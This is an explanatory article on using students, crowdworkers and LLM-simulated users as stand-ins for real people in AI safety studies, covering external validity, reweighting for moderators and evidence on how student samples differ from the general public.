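# Simulated users, crowdworkers and students as stand-ins for real people in AI safety studies

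## What stand-ins are and why AI safety studies use them

Research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often ends in a claim about people, such as that chatbot users will act on bad advice or that a trained reviewer would notice when an AI system is wrong. Frequently, the claim is about different people from those in the study. For example, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked whether chatbots help members of the public decide when to see a doctor. Their participants were adults paid to imagine having an illness described on a screen. A stand-in is a person or model that researchers study in place of the target population, which is the group their claim is about.

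Researchers used stand-ins long before AI. Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments on students for decades, and have argued for about as long over whether they should. Now a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can also stand in for a person by filling in a questionnaire or playing the part of a customer.

### What the studies try to find out

The most routine job for stand-ins is rating model answers. Developers pay people to judge which of two replies is better, or whether a single reply is any good. For *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of the advice that LLMs give, two raters from an online work platform stood in for the people who would be affected by such advice. They scored items against a written rubric, after four worked examples and a comprehension check.

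Other researchers ask whether people can supervise a system with more knowledge than they have, a problem known as scalable oversight. This is hard to study before such systems exist. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. The researchers pick a task at which the model does better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts mark the result only at the end. The non-experts stand in for everybody in a future where no human expert is good enough. This works only if they know little about the subject, so Bowman and colleagues dropped one of their five participants, who scored 84% unaided on a set of exam questions, compared with 57% for the others.

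In a more recent oversight study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a strong model argued for opposite claims about little-known technologies, and a judge with no expertise picked a side. The study gathered 507 decisions from people over five experiments. In the basic experiment, where each person judged a single debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The researchers also tested weaker LLMs as judges, but in most settings their accuracy did not improve by a comparable amount. Testing only LLM judges would therefore have given the researchers a different view of debate.

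Studies of harm to users have people use a chatbot and check whether they end up worse off. The medical-advice trial is one example, motivated by the fear that someone with an emergency will stay at home. Studies of misuse, often called human uplift studies, measure how much a model helps a person who means harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) took 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, 81% of them undergraduates, through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks together modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half the participants had LLMs as well as the internet, and the rest had the internet alone; 5.2% of the LLM group and 6.6% of the internet-only group finished the core tasks. The participants stood in for would-be attackers, but they were paid recruits from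 around Boston, and the researchers excluded anyone who refused to follow the safety rules.

### Who stands in for whom, and what it saves

AI safety studies often have one of two target populations, deployed users or expert overseers. Deployed users are people who use a released AI system for their own purposes. An expert overseer is a person with the knowledge and the responsibility to check an AI system's work in a given field, such as a physician who reviews a model's diagnoses. Deployed users are busy, and an experiment on them can do real harm. Expert overseers are expensive. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies. One had recruited law students for a study of legal work because practising lawyers cost too much.

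Students are the traditional answer to this problem because they are close at hand and their time is cheap. Druckman and Kam (2009), in *Students as Experimental Participants*, attribute their use to the practical and ethical difficulty of finding people who will agree to be manipulated, often in a laboratory. They cite a count of political science articles from 1990 to 2006, which found that students were used in a quarter of the experimental papers in general journals and over 70% of those in specialised journals.

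Crowdworkers are people paid by the task through an online platform such as Prolific or Mechanical Turk. Researchers who use these platforms don't have to find participants themselves. Prolific's *Your Models Are Outgrowing Your Evaluations* advertises more than 200,000 verified participants in 45 countries, for work that includes preference studies and attempts to provoke a model into misbehaving. Crowdworkers can also be very cheap. Bean and colleagues paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each for a study with 2,400 conversations, a total of roughly £2,900 before any platform fees.

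Human stand-ins can be expensive. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, the biology trial cost $1.9 million, or over $12,000 per participant, and occupied four people for more than a year. Most of that cost was fixed, and adding another model for participants to use would have been straightforward. Time may be the worse problem. Four new leading models came out while the trial ran, and a company typically has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release.

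This is much of the appeal of using an LLM as the participant. A silicon subject is a language model prompted to answer a survey or experiment as a person would. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to give the model attributes such as age, gender and education, describe one condition of the experiment, and ask how such a person would respond. A digital twin is a silicon subject built from data about one real person, such as old survey answers or an interview transcript. A silicon subject's answers are nearly instantaneous and cost little. Enthusiasts also point out that a model does not tire of a long questionnaire, and that it can be prompted to answer as a member of an elite, a small minority or a past generation. Its answers may not match what those people would say, and for people long dead there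 may be nothing to check them against.

A simulated user is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI system. This is harder than answering a questionnaire because the model has to choose, turn by turn, what to reveal, when to object and when to give up. Benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as changing a booking, often use simulated users. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) attributes this to lower cost and less organisational overhead than testing with people, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) adds that the experiments are fast and repeatable.

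Both human and artificial stand-ins can also reduce risk to people. Researchers cannot ethically give an untested chatbot to patients with chest pain. Bean and colleagues used written cases to limit that danger, and they also ran a version with simulated patients, which exposed no one to the advice. Misuse studies face a more basic obstacle, since real attackers do not volunteer for research.

### Construct, internal and external validity

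The value of the savings from using stand-ins depends on which conclusions the results can support. Researchers assess this using several kinds of validity, three of which matter most for stand-ins.

Construct validity is how well what a study did or measured matches the concept named in its conclusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about using speed as a measure. An AI tool may make people faster without making them more skilled, so a study that only times them doesn't measure skill. A paper can mislabel its participants in the same way, for example by calling crowdworkers "users".

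Internal validity is the extent to which a study shows that what the researchers varied caused the difference they saw. Random assignment is the main protection, because chance, rather than the participants' own inclinations, decides who gets the chatbot. But people in the comparison group may still use AI secretly. Hong and colleagues blocked LLMs on their internet-only group's devices, but 4 of its 76 members reported some use of AI tools for the study. The model can also change during a study, as it did in that trial when a new OpenAI model reached the LLM group about two weeks before the end. Paskov and colleagues reason that if everyone in a group gets the change at once, the comparison between groups may still be valid, but the result then describes a changing system rather than a single fixed model.

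External validity is the extent to which a causal effect found in a study holds outside it. If stand-ins undermine a study, they do so mainly by weakening its external validity. A well-randomised experiment on students gives a sound estimate of the effect on those students, and randomly assigning prompts to silicon subjects gives a sound estimate of how the prompts affect the model simulating them. It is doubtful whether either estimate holds for the target population.

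### Four ways a result can fail to carry over

Critics of an experiment tend to question the sample first. Druckman and Kam think this focus is far too narrow, and the older literature supports their view. In a 1963 definition quoted in *External Validity* (2015), Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley described external validity as the question of which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect generalises to. A result may therefore fail to carry over because the people, treatment, outcome measure or setting are different.

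In an invented example, a company runs a chatbot that gives advice about debt and wants to know whether a warning ("this advice may be wrong") makes its users check the advice before acting on it. Researchers recruit 800 crowdworkers. Each reads about a fictional person who owes money, talks to the chatbot for ten minutes on that person's behalf, and then says whether they would check the advice with a debt counsellor. A randomly chosen half see the warning before the conversation starts. Of these, 60% say they would check, compared with 40% of the rest. The company announces that its warning makes users more careful, by 20 percentage points.

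Crowdworkers can differ from the company's users in age, income and many other ways without changing the result, as long as the warning works equally well on everyone. The result can change if the two groups differ in a moderator, a trait that affects the size or sign of the effect. Suppose the warning raises checking by 30 points among newcomers to the chatbot and does nothing for people who have relied on it for months. If two-thirds of the crowdworkers are newcomers, the average effect in the study is 20 points. If only a tenth of the company's users are newcomers, the average effect among them is 3 points. Researchers could correct for this by reweighting the two groups, but only if they had recorded each participant's experience with the chatbot.

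The treatment may also differ. Participants in the study might have to click away a box containing the warning, while users of the released product see it as a grey line under the text field and stop noticing it after seeing it every day. The chatbot may also have changed. One researcher who spoke to Paskov and colleagues had noticed the same model refusing more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available.

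The outcome measure also differs from what the company cares about, which is whether a person in debt picks up the phone. The crowdworkers only said that they would check, on behalf of an imaginary person, and they had nothing to lose by saying so. A warning could easily change their survey answers without making people in debt any more likely to pick up the phone.

The setting includes the time, place and other conditions of a study. Every crowdworker in the invented study had to sit through the conversation to collect a fee, whereas a real user can close the window. Druckman and Kam describe a close parallel in research on political messages, where Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson found in 2008 that the effects were much less dramatic when participants could choose whether to receive the message. Timing can also hide an effect. In Druckman's survey experiment on a proposed casino, the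 economic argument for it did not change attentive respondents' opinions, probably because they had already seen that argument in the news.

After a study ends, it is harder to account for the effects of its setting than for differences among its participants. The sample included both newcomers and long-time users, so researchers could in principle compare them. But every participant was paid, so no reanalysis can show how payment affected the results.

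All four differences fit into one comparison. Write $Y(T,c)$ for the outcome a person would have under treatment $T$ in setting $c$, with $T=1$ for the warning and $T=0$ for no warning. The study estimates the average effect over its own participants, $P$:

$$E_{P}\,[\,Y(1,c)-Y(0,c)\,]$$

The company's claim is about a different quantity, in which a star marks the version that the claim concerns:

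$$E_{P^*}\,[\,Y^*(1^*,c^*)-Y^*(0^*,c^*)\,]$$

Recruiting the company's actual users would remove the star from $P$ but leave the other stars in place, because those users would still be paid to read about a fictional debtor and say what they intend to do. A simulated user changes the population from people to a language model. It usually changes the setting too, since a model has no debts and no other demands on its time.

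The starred quantities come from the claim, so a stand-in can be judged only against a specific claim about specific people. The same stand-in can be adequate for one claim and useless for another. If the company wanted to know only whether the warning does any good, the crowdworkers might well be enough, but they are not enough to support the 20-point figure. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), LLM judges prompted with the demographic profiles and COVID-19 beliefs of particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy after watching a debate, while the corresponding human judges reached 70.1%. That gap is good news for someone who wants models to do the judging, but it is an error of more than eight points for someone using them to predict how well people would judge.

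## Deciding whose behaviour the study must describe

Before choosing participants, researchers have to decide what kind of claim the study should support, and about whom. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for such claims. Researchers fill in the population and task, the kind of access to AI, the size of the change with its confidence interval, the human outcome, the comparison condition and the length of the study. They then state the limits beyond which the result needs further evidence. According to the guidelines, a claim that cannot fit this template probably overreaches. "Our warning makes users more careful" does not fit because it omits the size of the change and the comparison condition, and does not specify which users it means.

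Researchers should describe the population specifically enough that a recruiter would know whom to turn away. The guidelines suggest separating novices from expert practitioners, and people new to AI from those who know it well. Researchers should define the quantity they want to estimate just as carefully. List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, criticises economists for treating laboratory and field experiments as competing measurements of one thing. He argues that they estimate different things, such as how people behave in an artificial setting when they know someone is watching, and how they behave during their ordinary activities. The two results can therefore differ without either being wrong.

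### Five claims about one warning

Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives wrong answers, and a company tests a warning meant to stop people relying on them. The company measures reliance as the percentage of wrong answers that people accept. The experiment could support any of five claims.

The least demanding claim is that the warning *can* reduce reliance. Any sound experiment that finds a reduction establishes this, whoever took part. A claim about *sign* is that the warning reduces reliance, on average, among the company's users. The sample can get the size of the effect badly wrong as long as the direction is right. A *ranking* might be that the warning works better than making people wait ten seconds before they accept an answer. Both measures may help, so a sample that gets both signs right can still put them in the wrong order. An *effect size* is the amount by which the warning changes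 reliance, such as a cut of 12 percentage points. A *level* is how often something happens in one condition. For example, people who see the warning might still accept 30% of wrong answers.

Each claim requires more of the sample than the one before. Anyone who knows the level in every condition can work out the effects by subtraction, and the effects give the ranking and the signs. But the ranking and signs don't give the size of the effects, and the effects don't give the levels. This is a problem for safety work. A company deciding whether its chatbot is safe enough to release needs to know the level, because a warning that halves the number of mistakes may still leave too many.

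### Studies that do not aim to generalise

The classic defence of unrepresentative experiments is *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), by the psychologist Douglas Mook. He thought critics who dismissed studies for odd samples or artificial settings had often misunderstood the studies' purpose. Some experiments test a theory's prediction about what ought to happen in the laboratory. Others show what can occur, even if it rarely does. Druckman and Kam mention Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people followed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Milgram's participants did not have to be typical for the result to matter. Mook added that an artificial sample or setting can strengthen a generalisation, because an effect that appears in unfavourable conditions is probably robust.

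Showing that something can happen is more useful in AI safety than in most fields. If a chatbot talks one paid participant into stopping a prescribed medicine, its developer learns that the failure exists and can look for the cause, but doesn't learn how many patients would do the same. A null result is much weaker evidence, since people outside the sample may be easier to persuade. Mook's defence doesn't help an author who shows that something can happen and then writes that it does happen.

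### When a narrow sample gives the wrong effect

Most studies of users aim to generalise. To find out when an unrepresentative sample distorts an effect, Druckman and Kam simulated experiments on how persuasive a political message is. Each experiment had 200 people, half of them assigned to receive the message. One sample resembled students, 90% of whom had no settled opinions. Another resembled the general public, and a third resembled delegates at a party convention, 90% of whom had firmly settled opinions. When the message had the same 4-point effect on everyone, the estimates for all three samples averaged 4 points over 1,000 repetitions.

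They then let the effect depend on how settled a person's opinion was, written $Z$ and running from 0 to 1:

$$\text{effect}=5-5Z$$

The student sample now gave an average effect of 4.5, the public 2.5 and the delegates 0.5. So the narrow samples misled only when two conditions held together: $Z$ was a moderator, and its distribution differed between the sample and the target. For a moderator that splits people into two groups, the error is

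$$(p_{S}-p_{T})(\tau_1-\tau_2)$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the first group's shares of the sample and the target population, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the effects in the two groups. If either bracket is zero, the sample gives the right answer on average.

Even when both conditions hold, the researcher can correct the problem. Druckman and Kam reran the analysis with an interaction term between the message and $Z$. All three samples then gave the correct formula on average, although only 20 of the 200 simulated students had settled opinions. They conclude that critics should have to name the moderator they are worried about.

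The arithmetic is correct, and some of the wider evidence supports the argument. List cites work by Felix Holzmeister and colleagues, who found in 2024 that effects vary more with a study's design and analysis than with its population. But the recovery works only if the researcher has thought of the moderator, measured it, and recruited people who differ in it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts that most studies of this kind will use college students who are already highly motivated and familiar with AI. A study with only motivated participants cannot show whether motivation affects how much people gain from AI. Putting the burden of proof on critics also makes less sense when a plausible moderator is easy to name, such as experience with AI in almost any study of chatbot users.

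Druckman and Kam acknowledge that the argument does not extend to levels. Suppose that novices accept 60% of the chatbot's wrong answers and daily users accept 20%, and that the warning cuts both figures by 10 points. In a sample with 75% novices, reliance falls from 50% to 40%. In a user base with 25% novices, it falls from 30% to 20%. The study measures the 10-point effect correctly but overstates the level of reliance by 20 points. For the level to carry over, the sample has to match the user base on every trait that affects reliance, even traits that don't change how people respond to the warning.

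Groups that start at different levels also tend to show different effects. If the warning instead halves reliance in both groups, novices drop from 60% to 30% and daily users from 20% to 10%. The proportional effect is the same, but reliance falls by 30 points among novices and 10 among daily users. A researcher who knows that the sample starts from a different level should therefore not assume that the effect in percentage points will carry over.

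### Reweighting the sample

If researchers know the effect in each group, they can calculate the average for any mixture of groups:

$$\text{average effect}=\sum_g w_g\tau_g$$

Here $w_g$ is a group's share of the population and $\tau_g$ is the effect in that group. Suppose the warning cuts reliance on wrong answers by 20 points among novices and by 4 among daily users. A study whose participants are 75% novices will find

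$$0.75\times20+0.25\times4=16$$

If novices make up only 25% of the company's users, the effect among users is

$$0.25\times20+0.75\times4=8$$

The published figure would be twice the true one, even with no mistake in the experiment. It would still have the right sign, because the warning helps both groups and so helps any mixture of them. But the study could rank interventions wrongly. Suppose a ten-second delay cuts reliance by 10 points in everyone. The warning would look better than the delay in the sample, where it cuts reliance by 16 points, but would be worse among real users, where it cuts reliance by only 8. The warning is better only where novices make up more than 37.5% of the population.

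Researchers can get the same answer by weighting each participant by their group's share of the target divided by its share of the sample. Each novice then counts as a third of a person and each daily user as three. This makes the estimate less precise because it depends mostly on the smaller group. If outcomes vary equally within both groups, a study of 800 people weighted this way is about as precise as an unweighted study of 343.

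The right weights depend on whether the claim is about people or conversations. If each daily user has ten times as many conversations as each novice, novices account for about 3% of conversations, and the average effect per conversation is 4.5 points rather than 8. A company should count people if it is worried about how many come to harm, and conversations if it is estimating how many wrong answers get through.

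The weights can also go out of date. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, uses the term "temporal validity" for whether a finding still holds at a later time, and argues that rapid change in what social scientists study can be a large source of error. If novices fell to 10% of the company's users, the effect would shrink to 5.6 points even if nobody responded differently. Readers can redo the sum with current shares if a paper reports the 20 and the 4 separately, but not if it reports only the 16.

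### When reweighting fails

Researchers cannot reweight for a moderator they never measured. The guidelines recommend choosing subgroups in advance, including by AI literacy and baseline skill, and recruiting enough people to detect differences between the subgroups.

Adjusting for whatever traits are available is a poor substitute. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) tested this on two projects in which many laboratories had run the same psychology experiments, 680 studies at 65 sites in all. For each pair of sites, the researchers used one site's results to predict the other's, after adjusting for traits such as age, gender, education and political ideology. Their 95% prediction intervals contained the actual result less than 95% of the time, and in some cases did worse than intervals with no adjustment. They also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in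 which such traits explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

Jin and colleagues found that, on a standardised scale, the unexplained difference between two sites was usually no larger than the difference in their measured traits, so researchers could use the trait difference to estimate a plausible range for the unexplained one. But the laboratories in these projects were trying to copy each other. Jin and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold when one study recruits students and another recruits middle-aged people, which is much closer to what a researcher using stand-ins faces.

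Features of the setting cause a different problem, because everyone at a site shares them. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, tried to predict the effect of small loans in Bosnia from experiments in six other countries. Six countries allow only five independent comparisons, but the model had nine terms for lending conditions such as interest rates and loan sizes. More borrowers in the same countries would make each comparison more precise but would not increase the number of comparisons.

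They recommend reporting a range under stated assumptions. In a version of their simplest example, two trials test the chatbot warning. In the first, participants have no money at stake and see the warning as a line of grey text. In the second, their own money is at stake and they have to click the warning away, and the effect is 12 points larger. The company's users have their own money at stake but see grey text. If the effects of the two features add up, together they contribute 12 points, but the data don't show how much comes from each. If the company is willing to assume that neither feature changes the effect by more than 10 points, the effect for its users is between 2 and 10 points larger than in the first trial. For a product with both features, the second trial would have given the answer without that assumption.

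Finally, a group in the target may be missing from the sample. Statisticians use the term *overlap* for the requirement that every group in the target also appear in the study. Without it, calculating the missing group's weight involves dividing by zero. How much this matters depends on the group's share of the target. Suppose physicians are 10% of the chatbot's users, the study included none, and the average effect on everyone else is 8 points. If the effect on physicians could be anything from 0 to 20 points, the average over all users is between 7.2 and 9.2, which is probably good enough.

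Studies of oversight are often in a much worse position because their target population may consist entirely of experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty of them used lay people or crowdworkers, and 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. The studies averaged about 309 participants, but a larger sample of lay people would not show how experts behave. If the claim about the warning concerned only physicians, the range would be 0 to 20 points, the same range the researchers had assumed before collecting any data.

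## Using students in place of the general public

Critics have argued for 40 years that students are too unusual to represent everyone else. Economists have tested this claim by giving students and other adults the same tasks.

### The "narrow data base"

The psychologist David Sears made the classic case against using students in *College Sophomores in the Laboratory* (1986), whose subtitle refers to a "narrow data base". According to the summary in *From the Field to the Lab* (Frigau, Medda and Pelligra, 2017), he thought undergraduates had less settled attitudes, a less formed sense of self and stronger cognitive skills than older adults, and complied more readily with authority. Research based on such people could make everyone seem easier to influence than they are. Druckman and Kam point out that the argument was conceptual, and that Sears offered no evidence that student samples had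 produced wrong results.

In *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan extended the complaint from students to whole societies. They argued that behavioural scientists draw conclusions about humanity from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, who are often outliers by world standards. Some of the evidence comes from experiments that Henrich and others ran in 15 small-scale societies. One was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Levitt and List recount in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (2007) that the whale-hunting Lamalera of Indonesia made very generous offers and rejected very few, while the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, made low offers and often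 rejected them.

These complaints need different tests. Comparing American students with other Americans can show whether students are unusual for their country, but both groups live in the kind of society that Henrich and his co-authors considered unusual. The main comparisons of students with the public come from the United States, Britain, Norway, Spain and Italy, so even a close match between the two groups can't justify a claim about chatbot users in Nigeria.

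### Scrutiny, stakes and selection

Levitt and List's objection was to the laboratory as much as to the students in it. In their model, a person choosing an action $a$ cares about both morality and money:

$$U(a,v,n,s)=M(a,v,n,s)+W(a,v)$$

Here $W$ is the effect on the person's wealth and $M$ is the moral cost or benefit of the action. The stakes $v$ affect both terms, while social norms $n$ and scrutiny $s$ affect only the moral one. Laboratory participants know that someone is recording what they do and usually play for small sums. Levitt and List expected both features to make people look more generous than they are elsewhere.

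Much of Levitt and List's evidence comes from the dictator game, in which one person receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger. In an experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, 46% of people gave away at least 3 of their 10 dollars under normal conditions. When even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what, only 16% did, although Levitt and List acknowledge that other studies cast doubt on this result. The evidence on stakes is also mixed, as one study found that raising the sum from 10 to 100 dollars cut the median gift from 40% to 20% of the money, but another found no perceptible difference between 10 and 40 dollars.

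The most direct comparison is List's own experiment with sports card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although no rule obliged them to. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers did not know that they were in an experiment. When buyers could not have a card's quality checked, or were unlikely to come back, the price they offered had little relationship to the quality of the card they got. Levitt and List also suspected that people who volunteer for experiments are unusually cooperative. Dealers who had turned down the laboratory session seemed less generous at the show, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

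Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, replied that data from the field are not inherently more realistic. They wrote an outcome as a function of all its causes, $Y=f(X_1,\ldots,X_N)$. Unless the causes act separately, the effect of changing $X_1$ depends on the values of the others. A card show fixes those values just as arbitrarily as a laboratory does, so a researcher interested in offices can't assume that the show is the better guide. They also suggested that small stakes may be closer to daily life, asking how often people make decisions involving a month's income. They conceded more about students, accepting that students are unrepresentative in some aspects of behaviour, but they saw no problem with using students to test a theory that is supposed to apply to everyone.

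Colin Camerer went further in *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics* (2015). He found no replicated case of laboratory results failing to carry over to the field when researchers had deliberately matched the laboratory task to the field setting. Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, had answered an earlier version of his argument by saying there were still too few field experiments to support strong conclusions.

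Most of Levitt and List's objections would still apply if members of the public replaced students. In *Field Experiments*, List argued that for many laboratory games, a representative environment matters more than a representative sample.

### Students who volunteer

Laboratory participants are usually both students and volunteers, and either trait could make them unusual. *Experimental Subjects are Not Different* (Exadaktylos, Espín and Brañas-Garza, 2012) tried to separate the two effects using a representative sample of 765 people from one city. The sample included students and non-students, some of them volunteers for experiments and some not, so the study could compare students with non-students while holding volunteering fixed, and volunteers with non-volunteers while holding student status fixed.

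*Heterogeneous Motives in the Trust Game* describes the experiment in Granada, Spain. In late 2010, pairs of interviewers visited people at home and had them make five decisions in the dictator game, the ultimatum game and the trust game. In the trust game, a sender can pass money to a receiver, the experimenters increase it, and the receiver decides how much to send back. One participant in ten got paid. Exadaktylos and colleagues concluded that student volunteers are an appropriate group for studying social behaviour. Snowberg and Yariv (2018), in *Testing the Waters*, nevertheless cite the published version of Exadaktylos and colleagues' paper among studies in which non-students showed more concern for others. Both readings may be right, because students could be somewhat less generous than other people and still be suitable for studying generosity.

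There is little evidence that experiments attract unusually generous students. In *Do Lab Experiments Misrepresent Social Preferences?*, Falk, Meier and Zehnder (2013) used records of an unrelated charitable donation and found that more generous students were no more likely to take part in experiments. Snowberg and Yariv ran a paid survey, completed by 819 of the 899 undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and matched the answers to attendance records from the university's laboratory. In a dictator game with 100 tokens, the average undergraduate gave away 14. The average was 9 when they weighted students by how often they went to the laboratory, so regular participants were, if anything, less generous than their classmates.

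Snowberg and Yariv also had 97 students retake the survey in the laboratory, with the researchers in the room. Most answers barely changed. Scrutiny should make people more generous, but the students gave away less money than they had online. Giving also tended to fall when students simply repeated the survey. So an experimenter's presence may matter less than Levitt and List feared. But the students knew they were in a study both times, and Snowberg and Yariv say they cannot test whether this knowledge affects behaviour.

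### How students differ from other adults

Snowberg and Yariv gave the same half-hour survey to 1,001 people who matched the US population in age, income and gender, and to 995 workers on Mechanical Turk. Belot, Duch and Miller (2015), in *A comprehensive comparison of students and non-students in classic experimental games*, had 63 students and 65 other local people play five games in a new laboratory in Oxford. Cappelen, Nygaard and colleagues (2011), in *Social Preferences in the Lab*, compared 239 Norwegian students with 136 people from an area chosen to resemble the national population. In all three studies, students gave away much less of their money in the dictator game:

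| Study | Students | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Snowberg and Yariv | 14% | 39% (representative sample), 26% (Mechanical Turk) |
| Belot and colleagues | 16% | 35% (local non-students) |
| Cappelen and colleagues | 27% | 41% (representative sample) |

Students were generally closer to the selfish and rational person of economic theory. In Oxford, 57% of students gave nothing, compared with 17% of non-students. In the trust game, 35% of student senders passed on their money, compared with 82% of non-students. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by not cooperating whatever the other does, 68% of the Caltech students chose not to cooperate, compared with 46% of the representative sample. The Oxford groups differed less in games that did not involve sharing. In an auction where the best strategy was to bid exactly what the item was worth, 37% of students and 26% of non-students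 did so, but the difference was not significant.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the results, since the Oxford gap was largest in the dictator game, which was the easiest to understand. After adjusting for cognitive ability, age and gender, Belot and colleagues still estimated that students were 31 percentage points more likely to give nothing, though this estimate was less precise than the unadjusted one.

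The Caltech figures probably exaggerate the gap. Most of the students had taken earlier versions of the survey, and in the first one, 18 months before, their giving had been similar to that of the Mechanical Turk workers. Tokens were also worth three times as much to the students as to the other groups, so giving one away cost them more.

The results also depend on which students take part. Among the Norwegian men, business school students gave 20% and students of other subjects gave 26%; for women the figures were 27% and 36%. Frigau and colleagues compared 240 first-year economics students in Sardinia with a representative sample of 611 Sardinians. When giving was free but left the other person better off than the giver, 49% of the students and 47% of the wider sample gave. When giving cost them money, 11% and 29% did. The economics students were also more self-interested than the students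 of various subjects within the representative sample. Economics departments run many of the laboratories that recruit students, so their mailing lists may be a particularly poor source of typical people.

Snowberg and Yariv suggest using students' answers as a bound on the general public's. On most of their measures, the students' whole distribution of answers was shifted in one direction, so the difference did not come from a few extreme people. The public is therefore likely to be at least as generous as students and to score no higher on reasoning tests. A safety researcher might similarly argue that if 20% of students fall for a chatbot's mistake, at least 20% of the public would. But this requires knowing the direction of the difference, and students' experience with AI could make them either more alert to its mistakes or more trusting.

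### Which relationships carry over

Many researchers are less interested in levels than in how traits and behaviours are related. Snowberg and Yariv calculated 55 correlations among 11 traits and behaviours, such as risk aversion, generosity and lying, in each of their three samples. For 23 of the correlations, all three samples gave the same result (positive, negative or not significant). For only 4 did one sample show a significant positive correlation and another a significant negative one. For the other 28, the samples differed only in whether the correlation was significant.

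This is encouraging, but the test is lenient. It ignores the size of the correlations, and none of them is the effect of a randomly assigned treatment.

Other results from the same survey give less support for using students. In one version of the dictator game, every token given away became two tokens for the recipient, and in another it became half a token. The Caltech students gave an average of 26 tokens in the first version and 9 in the second. The Mechanical Turk workers gave 30 and 25, and the representative sample gave 39 in both. Snowberg and Yariv describe the response to these changes as similar across samples, but judging by the averages, it seems to differ. A researcher who studied only the students would have found a difference of 17 tokens between the two versions, while the representative sample showed almost none.

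In Norway, men from the general population responded most to this kind of incentive. Cappelen and colleagues varied whether money returned in the trust game was multiplied by one, two or four. Their estimates imply that moving from one to four raised the share returned by about 28 percentage points among men in the representative sample and 2 points among women. The increases were about 7 points for male students and 5 points for female students. The representative sample had only 52 men, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a study of students alone would have missed a large difference between men and women in the general population. Reweighting the students by gender would not have revealed it, because male students responded much less than other men.

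Results from students seem to match those from the general public better on the direction of an effect than on its size. In Sardinia, making giving costly reduced the share of givers by 38 points among the students and 18 points in the representative sample. In Oxford, groups of four played ten rounds of a public goods game, where each person could contribute to a shared fund or keep their money and benefit from what the others put in. The proportion contributing nothing rose from 24% to 52% among students and from 9% to 29% among non-students. Belot and colleagues treat such parallels as suggestive, since the changes they compared were not proper experimental treatments. On this evidence, students are a reasonable first guide to whether an intervention helps or hurts, but a researcher who needs to know how much it helps should study other people as well.

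### How noise can pass for a population difference

Snowberg and Yariv found that students answered more consistently than the other groups. To measure this, they asked about the same trait twice in slightly different ways. Suppose that each answer is a person's true tendency $X^*$ plus an independent random error $\nu$. The correlation between the two answers, $X^a$ and $X^b$, then shows how much of the variation is error:

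$$1-\mathrm{Corr}(X^a,X^b)=\frac{\sigma_\nu^2}{\sigma_{X^*}^2+\sigma_\nu^2}$$

For giving in the dictator game, the error share was 15% among Caltech students, 18% among Mechanical Turk workers and 37% in the representative sample. For a risky investment task, it was 43%, 47% and 59%, respectively.

Random error weakens correlations. If the true correlation between two traits is $r$, and their error shares are $e_1$ and $e_2$, researchers will on average observe

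$$r\sqrt{(1-e_1)(1-e_2)}$$

If risk-taking and generosity had a true correlation of 0.30 in every population, the error shares above would make it appear as 0.21 among the students and 0.15 in the representative sample. With 100 people in each sample, only the student correlation would be statistically significant at the 10% level. A researcher might conclude that the relationship exists only among students, even though the groups differ only in how carefully they answered. This difference in error probably explains many of Snowberg and Yariv's 28 partial disagreements. The representative sample lacked a significant correlation in 20 of them, compared with only 9 for the student sample, even though the student sample was smaller.

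Careless answers can also shift averages, because random choices on a scale from 0 to 100 average 50. If attentive people give away 14 tokens and 30% of a sample clicks at random, the sample will average about 25 and seem more generous than it is. Random clicking is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 14 and 39 tokens, though, since about 70% of the representative sample would have to be doing it.

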